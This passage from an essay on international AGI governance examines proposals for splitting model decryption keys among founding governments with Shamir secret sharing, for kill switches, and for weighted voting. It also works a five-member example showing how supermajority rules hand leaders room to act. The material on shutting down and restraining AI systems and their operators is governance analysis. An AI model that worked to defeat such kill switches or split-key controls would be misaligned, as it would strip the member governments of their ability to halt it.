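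MacAskill says this should happen only if it is technically feasible, and does not specify a method. One possible method is a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simple version, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. One other point on the line reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and so reveal the key. A more complicated curve can require six points to determine it. Each of the nine governments would hold one point on such a curve, so any six could recover the key, while any five would learn nothing about it.

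This protects a model in storage, but the organization has to decrypt the model to run it, unless special hardware can keep it protected during use. Once six governments had approved its use, a host country or a disloyal staff member might be able to copy it. The kill switches are supposed to deal with that danger, but the organization's staff would probably build and maintain them, so members would need their own engineers to test the switches regularly.

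MacAskill intended these devices to stop the United States from taking over the data centers, but they could also restrain the organization's leaders. However, a switch becomes harder to use as members come to rely on the service. If a shutdown would stop their hospitals, banks and power grids, governments would tolerate a lot from the leaders before using the switch. Founders could reduce this problem by keeping older, less capable systems available for essential services.

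Finke describes another arrangement from earlier proposals, in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The systems then run only while every country cooperates, whereas with a kill switch they run until somebody acts. Leaders who benefit from disagreement among members would therefore much prefer the kill switch.

The voting rules in MacAskill's plan provide weaker protection. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Enforcing the treaty would require two thirds, so the other members, with at most 48 percent between them, could not vote to enforce it against the United States. The switches and split weights would matter in such a dispute because they do not depend on those votes.

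Forethought gives two reasons for assigning each country a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens after AGI. If every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change. It would therefore make the first arrangement temporary and renegotiate it later, when people had thought more about the problem and could use AGI to help. But if the argument about world government is right, whoever controlled the systems by then could ignore the deadline, because the members would no longer be able to enforce it.

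### Restraining one member without freeing the leaders

The earlier five-member example can show why these safeguards conflict. The members want policies of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The organization's leaders want 8 and can act first. This time the member at 3 has 52 percent of the votes, and the other four have 12 percent each.

| Needed to overrule the leaders | Policies that survive | Result |
|---|---|---|
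| More than half of the votes | 3 only | 3 |
| Two thirds of the votes | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds of the votes and four of the five members | 3 to 7 | 7 |

Under a simple majority, the largest member, at 3, can overturn any other policy alone, so the leaders have no freedom, but one country controls the organization. If overruling the leaders takes two thirds of the votes, the largest member needs two allies, because one would bring it to only 64 percent. The member at 5 will not help push the policy below 5, so the leaders can set it there. If four of the five members must also agree, the member at 7 has to join them, and the leaders can set the policy as high as 7. Each added protection against the largest member moves the policy two points closer to what the leaders want.

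The conflict is much less severe if the leaders need permission before they act. MacAskill's plan requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model or release its weights, and six founders to decrypt it. Disagreement among members then blocks the leaders instead of protecting them. This works only if the leaders are unable to act without permission, so splitting control of the weights among the founders matters more than the wording of the treaty.

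Members will always have to make some decisions after the fact, because they cannot foresee everything that a powerful system or its operators might do. For these decisions, they could require fewer votes to suspend a system than to change policy. For example, three of the nine founders might be able to stop a system for 30 days, after which it would restart unless a majority of the founders voted to keep it off. Three governments could still misuse this power to demand favors, as a single government can when the WTO needs its consent to appoint a judge. But they would have only a month to persuade others, and members' own specialists could use that time to investigate what had happened.
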